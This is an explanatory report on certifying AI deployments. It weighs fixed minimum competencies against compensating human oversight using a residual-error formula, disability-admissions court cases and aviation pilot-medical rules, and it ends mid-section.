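# Minimum Competencies and Compensating Oversight in Certifying AI Deployments

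## The question and the arithmetic behind it

To certify an AI system is to decide, before it is used, that it is good enough for a stated task. The approver may work for a regulator, a court or the company that built the system, and often has to judge a system that does most of the task well and one part of it badly. Suppose a public agency wants an AI system to decide claims for food aid. The system handles ordinary claims reliably, but it is poor at working out the income of people with irregular earnings, such as seasonal workers. When it gets that wrong, a family that qualifies for help goes without. The official sponsoring the system knows this and proposes that a caseworker check its decisions. The approver can refuse certification until the system can assess irregular income, or accept the caseworker's checks as a substitute. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices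 faced versions of this choice long before AI.

### Terms

A minimum competency is the level of a particular ability that a person or system must show to be approved for a task. The idea comes from testing people. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) describes a licence as government permission to practise, which usually depends on schooling, supervised experience and at least one exam. Professional certification is more often voluntary and marks a more advanced level. The paper also notes that failing a competent candidate harms the candidate, while passing an incompetent one harms the public. With the food-aid system, both errors may harm the public, since claimants also lose out if the agency rejects a system that would have served them faster.

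A waiver excuses someone from a requirement in advance. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, suggests in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies consider granting waivers to applicants who can show they will achieve the rule's purpose by other means. A requirement is non-waivable if no safeguard, supervision or official discretion can excuse it.

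Compensating oversight is human supervision or automated monitoring that an approver accepts in place of an ability the system lacks or has not shown. The caseworker is an example. The approver could also impose a scope limit, which restricts the tasks, places, users or conditions the approval covers. Here it might confine the system to claimants with one salaried job. Or the approver could rely on escalation, in which the system hands a case to a human when it is outside the system's scope or too uncertain. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), warns against taking escalation for granted, since a system may register high uncertainty and still continue because it has no mechanism for handing over.

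### When the person looks

"A caseworker will check" can mean several things. If she reads each draft decision before the letter goes out, this is review before an action. The errors she spots harm nobody, but the review delays decisions and adds to the agency's wage bill. If she watches decisions go out on a screen and can halt the system, this is live monitoring with power to intervene, which helps only if she reacts before the harm occurs. If she looks for mistakes in last month's files, this is auditing.

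An audit finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, when the family has already been refused and may have gone a month without the money. It can still lead the agency to pay arrears and repair the system, and audits are how the agency learns its true error rate. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends sampling decision logs at a defined rate and gives 10% as an example. Such sampling can improve later decisions, but the EDPS treats oversight of the running system as the stage with most at stake because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

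A person present at the right moment may still be looking at the wrong thing. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) observe that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in one of its detailed commands, and that someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They describe it as "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible.

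### Two rules for passing

An exam in two subjects shows the rules an approver can apply. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a candidate scores 90 in arithmetic and 40 in reading. A compensatory rule lets strength in one subject make up for weakness in another, so the examiner averages the scores, gets 65 and passes the candidate. A conjunctive rule requires at least 60 in each subject, so the candidate fails on reading, however high the arithmetic score. Examiners can also mix the rules, for instance by requiring an average of 60 and at least 50 in each subject.

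Medical schools do combine an overall pass mark with separate minimums. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students work through a series of simulated tasks called stations. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, report that many institutions require students to pass a minimum number of stations, such as 11 of 16, as well as reach the overall mark. Without that minimum, a student could in principle fail most stations and still pass by scoring highly on a few. Some examiners also require everyone to pass one particular "killer station". Homer and Russell think this is hard to defend, because a single station is too unreliable a measure to decide whether a student passes. They also object to fixing the minimum number of stations in advance, since stations are harder in some years than in others.

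Under a conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to pass every test, a competent candidate becomes more likely to fail as tests are added. If a candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all ten is only about 60%.

The food-aid sponsor is asking for an unusual compensatory rule, in which one party's strength makes up for another's weakness. Section 21.21(b) of the US federal aviation regulations is similar. It allows a design that doesn't meet an airworthiness provision to receive a certificate if other factors "provide an equivalent level of safety". However, no feature may make the aircraft unsafe for its category, and the design must still meet the noise and emissions limits. A draft policy from the FAA, which issues the certificates, counts accepted compensating factors as part of the airworthiness standard.

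### How much a reviewer can make up for

A short formula shows how far oversight can stand in for ability. Let e be the system's harmful error rate, the fraction of its decisions that would do harm if nobody intervened. Let s be the review share, the fraction of decisions a supervisor examines before they take effect, and d the catch rate, the fraction of harmful errors in those reviewed decisions that she notices and stops in time. The residual error rate r, the fraction of all decisions that are harmfully wrong and get past her, is then

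r = e(1 − s·d)

If the agency picks files for review at random, a share s of the errors reaches the caseworker. She stops a share d of those, and all other errors go out.

Suppose the approver will tolerate a residual error rate of 0.5%, or 50 harmful errors in 10,000 decisions, and the system's own rate is 4%, or 400. If the caseworker reviews every decision, she must stop 350 of the 400, a catch rate of 87.5%. Experiments on people checking machines give reason to doubt that reviewers routinely reach that rate. Stopping an error also takes two skills, noticing it and correcting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the main US food-aid programme in which software flags suspect cases and staff correct them, sets the chance of flagging a detectable error at 80% and the chance of correcting a flagged one at 80% in its base case. Together, those give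 a catch rate of only 64% for detectable errors. A 64% catch rate would reduce the system's 4% error rate to 1.44%, nearly three times the target.

Now suppose the agency can review only 10% of decisions. The caseworker sees 1,000 files containing about 40 errors. Even if she stops them all, 360 errors remain, a residual error rate of 3.6%. Better training cannot help, because the remaining errors are in files she never opens. With a perfect reviewer checking 10% of decisions, the agency can meet the target only if the system's own error rate is about 0.56% or less, which is almost the same as the target.

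Turned around, the formula gives the worst system a given arrangement can carry. If r* is the target, then e can be no higher than r*/(1 − s·d). For a target of 0.5%, the highest tolerable values of e are:

| Review share | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 95% | Catch rate 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53% | 0.54% | 0.55% | 0.56% |
| 50% | 0.67% | 0.83% | 0.95% | 1.00% |
| 100% | 1.00% | 2.50% | 10.00% | no limit |

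Unless a perfect reviewer reads every file, the formula implies some minimum for the system. The one minor exception is a reviewer who reads every file and misses fewer than one error in 200, which would meet this particular target even if the system were always wrong. The formula's minimum differs from a non-waivable one because it depends on s and d, so a sponsor can lower it by hiring more or better reviewers.

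The sponsor may reply that nobody would pick files at random once the weakness is known. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claims involve irregular income and account for 310 of the 400 errors. A perfect reviewer who reads just those 1,000 files lowers the error rate to 0.9%, compared with 3.6% under random selection. The share of errors that reach the reviewer, here 77.5%, replaces s in the formula. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), on checking the answers of language models, proves a related identity: the error rate among unreviewed answers equals the overall error rate times the share of errors that review misses, divided by the share of answers left unreviewed. For the food-aid claims that gives 4% × 0.225 / 0.9, or 1%, which matches the 90 errors in the 9,000 ordinary claims.

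Aimed review still does not meet the target in this example. Limiting the system's scope works better. If human caseworkers decide the irregular claims, the system's error rate on the remaining claims is 1%, and a reviewer who reads all of them needs to catch only 50% of the errors to meet the target. However, the agency then gives up automating the hard cases, and it needs to count the caseworkers' errors on them separately.

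Ordinary accuracy scores do not show how well a system can direct reviewers to the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *READY or Not*, a Scale AI framework for qualifying AI agents, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each system stated its confidence, and a clinician reviewed the audits it was least sure of. Two systems had nearly equal accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a 76% target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) goes further in theory, with rules for selecting as few decisions as possible for review while keeping the share of errors that escape near a target. Its guarantee assumes that review stops every error it covers, so d is 100%.

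When nobody has measured the reviewers' performance, Chatrath and colleagues make it a declared assumption and compute a break-even value, the weakest review with which the arrangement still qualifies. The 87.5% catch rate above is also a break-even value, but they express theirs as the share of reviewed cases that end up right. That measure can overstate a reviewer's contribution. If a system has a 4% error rate and she approves every decision without reading it, 96% of the cases still end up right. To raise that to 99.5%, she must catch 87.5% of the errors. They also require the evidence to clear the target with a margin for chance. Showing at 95% confidence that the residual error rate is no higher than 0.5% takes about 600 consecutive cases without a harmful error.

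### What the formula leaves out

A short delay in payment and a winter without food aid each count as one harmful error in r, which does not measure severity. An approver who cares about the difference needs a second limit. Chatrath and colleagues allow for one, such as a cap on the probability of a specified severe event. An arrangement must then meet both this limit and the average target, which adds a conjunctive rule to a framework that otherwise lets oversight make up for ability.

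Reviewers also overrule correct decisions. Suppose the caseworker reads everything, catches 87.5% of the errors, and turns one correct decision in a hundred into a harmful one. Her mistakes add 0.96 percentage points to the residual error rate, raising it from 0.5% to 1.46%. When a system is right 96% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly overrules even a small share of its correct decisions can add more errors than she removes.

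The formula also assumes that every error is equally visible, but in practice the system and the reviewer may make the same errors. If both rely on the same outdated wage record, both will reach the same wrong income. If 100 of the 400 errors are of this kind, a caseworker who catches the other 300 still leaves an error rate of 1%. The food-aid simulation has the same limit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* notes that even a detector that is perfect on the types of error it can detect will miss other types, which ordinary review of unflagged cases has to find.

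The variables e, s and d are also not independent. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer checked figures that another AI had extracted from company accounts. According to its instructions, a full check would take 27 minutes and an escaped error would waste ten hours, so checking saved time on average only if the stated error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that rate. A reviewer who behaved like this would stop checking when a system's error rate fell from 6% to 4%, and the residual error rate would rise. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but a human supervisor with a quota faces a similar trade-off.

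A sponsor will use that sum to decide what to offer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that reviewing an item lowers expected loss only if review reduces the chance of error by more than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If review reduces that chance from 4% to 0.5%, an error must cost more than about 29 times as much as a review. The agency's loss from a wrongful refusal may be below that threshold even when the family's is far above it, so the answer depends on whose losses are counted.

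### Two positions

People who want fixed minimums and people who want to let oversight substitute for ability can both accept the formula. They disagree about whether s and d will stay at the values the sponsor promised, whether the worst errors should be averaged with the rest, and what is lost by refusing a weak system.

The argument for fixed minimums runs as follows.

1. Nobody can catch some failures in time. Oversight works in the gap between an output and its effect, and some tasks leave no gap, or one too short for a person to use. For those errors the catch rate is zero whatever the staffing, and only the system's own ability protects anyone.
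2. Supervision decays. The approver sees a catch rate at the start, and workload and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, then wear it down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human control inside the decision loop the strongest and slowest kind, and one that "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, who runs a compliance consultancy, adds that the ability to oversee is invisible in the output and fades precisely when the system is good. The EDPS lists countermeasures, among them rotating operators, capping their workload and planting false anomalies to keep them alert. It nonetheless holds that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should stay out of production until its developers have dealt with the risks.
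3. Waivers spread under commercial pressure. Once one sponsor has a weakness excused, competitors can ask for the same. Margolis and colleagues cite a 1989 finding that licensing bodies often lowered pass marks where professionals were scarce, a practice that testing standards reject. The Cicero Institute, in *Accountable Rule Waivers* (2024), a think tank's case for making waivers easier to get, concedes that most existing waiver mechanisms benefit large firms with resources and connections.
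4. Therefore some minimum competencies should be non-waivable, and oversight should add to them without replacing them.

The argument for substitution starts from the people whom the decisions affect.

1. What matters is the safety of the whole arrangement. A family suffers from r, and gains nothing from a low e if the arrangement around the system is poor. Chatrath and colleagues accordingly define reliability as a property of the human and the AI together under a stated review policy.
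2. Fixed lists exclude useful systems. Each added requirement turns away some candidates who would have done the job safely, and a list written for one kind of candidate may fit another badly. Margolis and colleagues recount how a Utah licensing board ordered a hair braider to stop working without a cosmetology licence, until a court found that her service lay outside the board's interest in protecting the public. Refusal has victims too: if unaided caseworkers wrongly refuse 2% of claims, blocking a supervised system that achieves 0.5% harms 150 families in every 10,000.
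3. Supervised use produces the evidence that later justifies autonomy. Professions commonly require supervised practice before they grant a licence. For AI that controls physical equipment, Zhu and Cai propose a similar sequence: simulation, trials with harmless materials, bounded work under expert supervision with stop conditions fixed in advance, then deliberately introduced faults. Longer unattended operation comes only after that. An approver who forbids supervised use until a system has proved itself may never see the proof.
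4. Therefore an approver should accept any combination of ability and oversight that demonstrably meets the target, and should let the review share fall as the record improves.

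## Professional licensing: Southeastern Community College v. Davis

In 1979 the US Supreme Court considered whether a nursing school must accept close supervision as a way to compensate for a student's hearing loss. Frances Davis was a licensed practical nurse, the grade below registered nurse, and wanted to enter the registered-nurse programme at Southeastern Community College in North Carolina. Her hearing loss was serious. An audiologist expected a better hearing aid to let her detect sounds almost as well as a hearing person, but she would still understand speech only by reading lips. Anyone talking to her would first have to get her attention and let her see their face.

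The college consulted Mary McRee, the executive director of the state's nursing board, who thought Davis could not practise safely and that changing the clinical training enough to make it safe could deny her much of what it was meant to teach. The nursing staff reconsidered at Davis's request and voted to refuse her. *Retreat of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973* (1980), a law-review comment on the case, records, however, that the director of nursing at a hospital where Davis had worked would have hired her as a registered nurse in its skilled nursing facility. McRee had called Davis unsafe even as a practical nurse, apparently unaware that the board had licensed her as one.

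### "Otherwise qualified"

Davis sued under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids any programme that receives federal money to exclude an "otherwise qualified handicapped individual" solely because of the person's disability. The dispute was over the word "otherwise". It could mean that a person qualifies if she meets every requirement except those her disability prevents her from meeting, or that she qualifies only if she meets all of them despite her disability. The department that wrote the regulations had noted that, under the first reading, a blind person who met every other condition would be "otherwise qualified" to drive a bus.

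The trial court ruled for the college. It reasoned that surgical masks make lipreading impossible in operating rooms and intensive care, where a doctor may need a nurse to act at once on a spoken instruction. The appeals court reversed. It told the college to reconsider Davis's application without regard to her hearing, and saw no reason to keep her out of the whole profession just because some nursing jobs were closed to her. It also suggested that the college might have to modify the programme for her, even at considerable expense.

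The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the college. In *Southeastern Community College v. Davis*, Justice Powell (1979) defined an otherwise qualified person as one who can meet all of a programme's requirements in spite of the disability. A school may not assume from the disability alone that someone cannot function, but it may set reasonable physical requirements for clinical training and hold every applicant to them.

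### Why the Court did not require supervision

The Court considered two ways for Davis to complete the programme. An instructor could supervise her individually whenever she attended patients, which is compensating oversight. Or the college could drop some required courses and train her for only part of a registered nurse's work, which is a scope limit. According to Davis's brief, as *Retreat of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973* reports it, the college's witnesses admitted that she could perform adequately in the clinical programme with special training and individual supervision. The Court's refusal to require supervision therefore did not depend on a finding that it would fail to protect patients.

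Powell noted that the regulations required schools to provide aids such as sign-language interpreters but excluded services of a personal nature, and he reasoned that an instructor's constant attention went well beyond an interpreter's help. Without that attention, the college could prudently let Davis take only the academic classes, which would not give her even a rough equivalent of a nurse's training. He also relied on the purpose of the course. Nobody had disputed that it was meant to train nurses who could serve the profession "in all customary ways", and *Davis v. Southeastern Community College* (1976), the trial court's decision, had tied that purpose to the state's licence for registered nurses. The licence did not provide for an instructor, so a graduate who had needed one at every bedside would have gone on to work without that supervision.

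The last reason was that other sections of the Act expressly require affirmative action from federal agencies and contractors, while section 504 only forbids discrimination. Powell concluded that section 504 did not require a school to lower its standards or modify them substantially, and that the department had no authority to create such a duty by regulation.

Under *Davis*, a school may have to make accommodations but need not fundamentally change its programme. Powell admitted that the line between the two would not always be clear, and that refusing to modify a programme could sometimes amount to discrimination. The Supreme Court clarified the line in two later decisions. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), it explained that a body receiving federal money may have to make reasonable modifications, but not fundamental or substantial ones. In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987),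 it said that an accommodation is unreasonable if it imposes undue financial and administrative burdens or fundamentally alters the programme.

At trial, Davis's lawyers did not contest the college's view that she could not function adequately even with aids such as sign interpretation, so the Court accepted a point that better-prepared lawyers might have disputed. The ruling also allowed the college to refuse her without forbidding a more willing college to admit her and pay for the instructor. The Court held only that an applicant could not compel a school to accept supervision in place of hearing, so hearing was not a non-waivable requirement in this report's sense.

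### Another person's eyes and ears

The instructor proposed for Davis would have watched for her mistakes. In three later cases, the applicant instead wanted an intermediary who would pass on what the applicant could not see or hear and leave the judgement to the applicant. In the formula for residual error, an instructor who stops mistakes raises the catch rate, d, while an intermediary affects the error rate, e, because the quality of the applicant's decision depends on the quality of the intermediary's description.

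Cheryl Fischer lost her sight while studying chemistry at Case Western Reserve University. She graduated with honours, with help from readers and laboratory assistants, and applied to the university's medical school. According to the Ohio Supreme Court's *Ohio Civ. Rights Comm. v. Case W. Res. Univ* (1996), the school used a guideline from the Association of American Medical Colleges that required candidates to observe patients accurately, using their own vision. Its objection to trained intermediaries was that the candidate's judgement would be "mediated by someone else's power of selection and observation".

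One interviewer wanted to admit her and two did not. Mildred Lam, a professor of medicine, listed 43 conditions that doctors need good vision to diagnose, including jaundice, and 21 procedures that they need it to perform. She argued that using an intermediary would take too long in an emergency, and that an examination would be only as accurate as the intermediary's observations.

Fischer's side had a counterexample in David Hartman, who was totally blind and had graduated from Temple University's medical school in 1976 and become a psychiatrist. Tutors described microscope slides to him and drew structures on a raised-line board. On the wards, nurses and other students did the visual parts of an examination and told him what they saw, and he relied on radiologists to read X-rays. He estimated that the anatomy professors spent two or three times as long tutoring him as they spent on an average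 student. He was in surgery three or four hours a day, one or two days a week, while his classmates were there six or seven hours every day.

The Ohio Civil Rights Commission took Hartman's career as evidence that Fischer could finish the course with reasonable help, and ordered the school to admit her. The Ohio Supreme Court upheld the school's refusal, allowing it to keep sight as an essential ability and to reject an intermediary as a substitute. Hartman's record supports both sides to some extent. He showed that a blind student could qualify as a doctor, but Temple, which had volunteered to take him, changed much of the course to make that possible. Case Western's committee knew about him but contacted neither him nor Temple.

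Michael Argenyi, a deaf medical student with cochlear implants, had more success. He asked Creighton University for live captions in lectures and, in clinics, for oral interpreters, who silently mouth what others say so that a deaf person can lip-read it. The National Association of the Deaf, which helped represent him, says Creighton refused both and would not let him bring interpreters even at his own expense. Courthouse News reported that he borrowed $114,000, on top of tuition, for hearing technology and interpreters.

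The trial judge ruled for the university without a trial. The Eighth Circuit's *Argenyi v. Creighton University* (2013) reversed, finding enough evidence to dispute whether the school had denied Argenyi an equal opportunity to gain the same benefit from medical school as other students. In a July order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2013) repeated the appeals court's key question, including whether Creighton had discriminated by barring an interpreter from his second-year clinic. A jury found for Argenyi that September. A medical student has to understand what patients say, but on this outcome he may do so through an interpreter.

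The Iowa case most resembled Fischer's. Aaron Cannon, who is blind, wanted to study at Palmer College of Chiropractic with a sighted reader who would describe X-rays to him. The college called sight essential because chiropractors must read X-rays to adjust a spine safely. It said a reader would in effect be doing the interpreting. As Foley reported for the Associated Press, the Iowa Supreme Court ruled 5–2 in 2014 that a reader would not "fundamentally alter" the programme. The dissent, quoted by Iowa Appeals, a blog on the state's appellate courts, warned that a blind student would be interpreting X-rays from what an "untrained reader" told him, and that a misread image could cause "lifelong paralysis".

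The helper's role explains some of the difference between these outcomes. An interpreter repeats words and has little to decide, while someone describing an X-ray has to choose what to mention and may leave out a faint line that a trained reader would have noticed. On that reasoning Argenyi should win and Fischer should lose, but Cannon should lose too. The Iowa and Ohio courts seem to have disagreed instead about how far to trust a school's own account of what its programme requires.

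### Who decides what is essential

Critics of *Davis* object that a list of essential abilities may describe only how people have usually done a job. *Retreat of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973* points out that law books are rarely in Braille, so a law school could call sight a technical requirement and exclude every blind applicant. It also cites a 1978 government report that found more than 150 nurses with impaired hearing already working for the federal government, and notes that amplifying stethoscopes existed. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Chiropractic School Must Accommodate Blind Students*, Palmer began requiring students to read X-rays only a few years before Cannon arrived, and his side argued that two earlier blind graduates were licensed and practising successfully.

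Such lists persist. Crafton Hills College's *Technical Standards for ADA Compliance*, written for nursing students, requires both "auditory ability" and the ability to detect alarms and changes in breath sounds. Detecting these is the task, and hearing is one bodily means of doing it. A nurse with a flashing alarm and a visual display of breath sounds might do the task without hearing.

Schools can reply that patients need some list of requirements, and that a bad entry is a reason to correct the list. Courts can also make schools justify their entries. Hunter College's *cases that shaped disability services in education* summarises the test from *Wynne v. Tufts*, a case lost by a medical student who wanted an alternative to multiple-choice exams. Before refusing an accommodation, officials with relevant experience should consider the request, seriously examine its effect on the programme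 and the alternatives, and reach a rational conclusion. Because the test examines how carefully a school reached its decision, a careful committee that shares its profession's prejudices could still pass.

The burden of proof therefore matters. In Ohio, the side seeking admission must first show that the applicant could safely and substantially perform the essential requirements with reasonable accommodation. Only then must the school show that the accommodation is unreasonable. The Iowa majority, by contrast, faulted Palmer for not showing that its curriculum would fundamentally change. An applicant who has never been allowed to try will often lack the evidence required in Ohio. Wrongful refusals also take a long time to correct. In *Adjusting Attitudes*, Cannon (2015) recalled deciding on chiropractic twelve years earlier, and by then he was working as a software accessibility engineer.

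### Examinations, then supervision

Professional licensing uses fixed minimums and supervision at different stages. Most new US doctors must pass all three Steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination to get a licence. This requirement is conjunctive across the Steps, but the marking within each Step is compensatory.

Doctors also train under supervision as residents. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US residency programmes, defines three levels:

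- Under direct supervision, the supervising doctor is with the resident during the key parts of the encounter with the patient, or in some circumstances watches by a live link.
- Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is not watching but is immediately available to give guidance, and can step in to supervise directly.
- Under oversight, the supervisor reviews the care afterwards and gives feedback.

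First-year residents begin under direct supervision. Their teachers then grant more independence according to the resident's ability and the patient's needs, and each programme must set an escalation rule for when a resident has to call a senior doctor. Because the third level of supervision is an audit, a programme moves residents to it for tasks they have shown they can do. The same resident may need direct supervision for a harder procedure on the same day. Proposals to license clinical AI borrow from this arrangement.

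Supervision during residency compensates for abilities that the resident has yet to acquire but is expected to. It does not excuse a failed examination, and the programme withdraws it as the resident becomes more competent. The supervision by an instructor proposed for Davis had no planned end, because supervised practice would not have restored her hearing, though she might have found other ways to do the same work.

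Oregon lets candidates for a law licence do supervised practice instead of sitting the bar examination. Its Supreme Court approved this route, the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, in 2023, and it opened the following year. A candidate does 675 hours of legal work under an experienced lawyer and assembles a portfolio for the state's bar examiners to grade. The portfolio must include at least eight pieces of legal writing, and the candidate must also lead two client interviews or counselling sessions and two negotiations.

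The supervising lawyer protects clients during supervised practice but does not substitute for the candidate's own competence after licensing. Oregon replaced the evidence examiners use, but they still decide whether the candidate is good enough, and they can assess skills, such as negotiating, that a written exam hardly tests. The portfolio is stricter in one respect, because candidates cannot make up for a missing negotiation with good writing. Its pass rate cannot show whether it protects the public as well as the bar examination does, since candidates choose their route and employers choose whom to supervise. Comparing complaints and disciplinary findings against the two groups over several years of practice would provide better evidence.

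### Where software differs

Section 504 gives rights to people. Davis and Fischer could demand reasons because exclusion kept them out of a career, and the law on accommodations exists to stop schools from excluding people carelessly. A software company has no comparable claim. The agency considering the food-aid system can reject it without first asking whether a caseworker could make up for its weakness with irregular incomes, and if it should ask, it should do so for the claimants' sake.

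A resident also learns from being supervised, but a fixed model may be no better at assessing a seasonal worker's income after a thousand corrections than before. Corrections improve the model only if its developers use them to retrain or modify it, and the approver then has a changed system to assess. Otherwise, a record of supervised use can show that the model was better than the approver feared, but gives no reason to expect it to improve. An approver who copies the residency ladder should therefore base any reduction in supervision on measured performance rather than time in use.

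Software is easier to accommodate in another respect. The Court in *Davis* reasoned in part that the course led to a general licence, under which Davis would have worked without the instructor. The approver of an AI system can instead certify it only for certain claims and only while a caseworker reviews them. Supervision can then be a permanent condition of use, provided that the agency keeps paying for it and somebody checks that the caseworker is still reading the files.

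## Aviation: counting on a pilot to respond

Airline pilots already work under permanent supervision of this kind. A pilot whose heart condition rules out flying passengers alone may still fly them with a healthy colleague, and regulators have quantified how much the colleague reduces the risk. Regulators also rely on pilots to correct the aircraft's own systems when these fail, but nobody had quantified how much this reduced the risk on the Boeing 737 MAX.

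### The 1% rule

A doctor who examines a pilot after a heart attack has to decide how much risk of another one in flight is tolerable. Under the 1% rule, the pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if the chance of medical incapacitation is no more than about 1% a year. *Refreshing the "1% Rule"* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023), a review by two FAA researchers, traces the idea to a 1973 paper that tied pilots' medical risk to the risk engineers accepted in aircraft. A British workshop on aviation cardiology proposed the rule itself in 1984.

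*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the derivation. Some countries had set themselves a limit of one fatal accident in ten million flying hours. They allotted a tenth of that to human failure, and a tenth of the human share to medical incapacitation, which left one fatal accident in a billion hours. A pilot with a 1% yearly risk meets that target as follows:

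1. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
2. Incapacitation endangers the aircraft only near the ground. On a one-hour flight this means the first and last three minutes, a tenth of the time, so the risk falls to one in ten million.
3. If a pilot collapses in those minutes, the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 times. Multiplying by 0.01 gives one in a billion.

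In the formula for residual error, the review share is 1 because the second pilot watches the whole flight. The catch rate is 100% in cruise and 99% near the ground, or 99.9% overall.

Without a second pilot, neither reduction applies, because nobody can take over even in cruise. A pilot at the 1% limit would then cause a fatal accident about once every million hours, which is ten times the target rate for accidents from all causes. To meet the medical target alone, a pilot would need a yearly incapacitation risk of about 0.001%. Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The Annual Incapacitation Rate of Commercial Pilots*, counted 40 incapacitations, in flight and off duty, among 16,145 British commercial pilots in 2004. That is 0.25% a year, about 250 times that 0.001% limit. Stricter medical examinations could not reduce the risk that far, and the ICAO chapter says that the 1% rule cannot apply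 to a solo pilot in public transport. Some countries still apply it to private pilots, who are held to a lower safety standard.

Accident records are consistent with this. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found 98 cases of pilot incapacitation between 1975 and early 2006. Most occurred in airline operations, but all ten that ended in a fatal accident were on single-pilot flights. The comparison is rough because single-pilot flights also differ from airline flights in their aircraft and pilots.

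### Where the one in a hundred came from

The figure for the second pilot's failures comes from one simulator study, which the medical director of a British airline published in 1984. During routine competency checks, the airline staged more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments of flight. It added another major failure in 500 of them. Of the 800 with no other failure, one in 400 ended in a simulated crash. The rule uses only this second group, on the ground that a collapse and a serious technical fault will hardly ever coincide. It raises the rate to one in 100 because crews in a simulator may expect trouble.

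A crash rate of one in 400 over 800 trials means about two crashes. With so few, the true rate in the simulator could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 3,300 to one in 110. The fourfold increase therefore covers little more than the uncertainty due to chance, and leaves almost no margin for the difference between a simulator and a real cockpit.

Greenhaw and Tvaryanas list this figure among the rule's weakest assumptions. A 2004 paper suggested one in 200 instead, and people in the field disagree about how far better technology and crew training have lowered the failure rate since 1984. If flights average two hours and 3% of flying time is spent near the ground, Greenhaw and Tvaryanas's formula gives one fatal accident in a billion hours at a yearly medical risk of about 2.8% if the second pilot fails once in 100 times, 5.7% if once in 200, and 11.4% if once in 400. Canada already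 accepts 2%, and 5% for a pilot who flies with a certified safety co-pilot. The FAA had not adopted the rule by 2023, and Greenhaw and Tvaryanas suggested repeating the simulator study with the industry before relying on its result.

The rule also works better for a collapse than for confusion. A subtly incapacitated pilot may look well but keep flying badly. The ICAO chapter advises crew members to suspect subtle incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken communications. The hardest case, according to the chapter, is a captain who is disoriented or obstinate but physically able and still talking. In one report to NASA's confidential safety scheme, a pilot described telling the captain twice that they were descending through their assigned altitude. The captain corrected slowly, and the aircraft sank 400 feet below that altitude the first time and 500 feet the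 second. The reporting pilot had noticed the error at once but left the captain to correct it.

Evans (2009), ICAO's head of aviation medicine, concedes in his talk *Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* that many illnesses, especially psychiatric ones, are not well suited to numerical assessment. He defends the rule because it makes decisions more consistent and reduces the influence of "eminent opinion". The rule also helps anyone judging compensating oversight, because it attaches a number to each assumption, so a critic can say which one is wrong and work out what follows.

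### A licence that requires a co-pilot

Under European law, a professional pilot who falls short of the full medical standard may receive a certificate marked "valid only as or with qualified co-pilot". *MED.B.001 Limitations to medical certificates* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, 2019) requires the other pilot to be fully qualified on that type of aircraft, be under 60, and not have the same limitation. Only the licensing authority's medical assessor may impose or lift the limitation.

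Even with the limitation, an applicant is unfit if their condition is likely to interfere with safe flying or cause sudden incapacity. Otherwise, the rules allow many substitutes for bodily ability and often call for a spare. For instance, a pilot may fly with hearing aids but should have extra batteries within reach.

*Medical Incapacitation*, guidance from New Zealand's civil aviation regulator, shows how the same person can be fit for one job and unfit for another. Someone who has had a small heart attack, and has entirely normal heart tests six months later, may be an acceptable risk as a private pilot but not as the only pilot on a commercial passenger flight. For the same medical facts, the approver changes the limits on what the pilot may fly.

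### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider long flights on which both pilots handle take-off and landing, but one of them sleeps during part of the cruise. Each pilot would get more rest, and an airline could fly a long route with two pilots where it now needs three or four. The 1% rule counts incapacitation in cruise as harmless only because a second pilot is awake in the cockpit, so it does not cover the hours when one pilot is asleep.

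Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*. They conclude that the plan would need a new method of assessing medical risk, and that pilots who must fly with a co-pilot, or who are over 60, could not take part. Removing the co-pilot's supervision for two hours would thus undermine medical approvals that doctors had granted because of it.

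EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots at work throughout. For about two dozen situations, from a routine handover to a fire, they described how a normal crew responds and worked out what would change with one pilot asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The single-pilot period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, including the time to wake the other pilot and hand over.

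Most of the trouble lay in replacing things that a second pilot does merely by being there:

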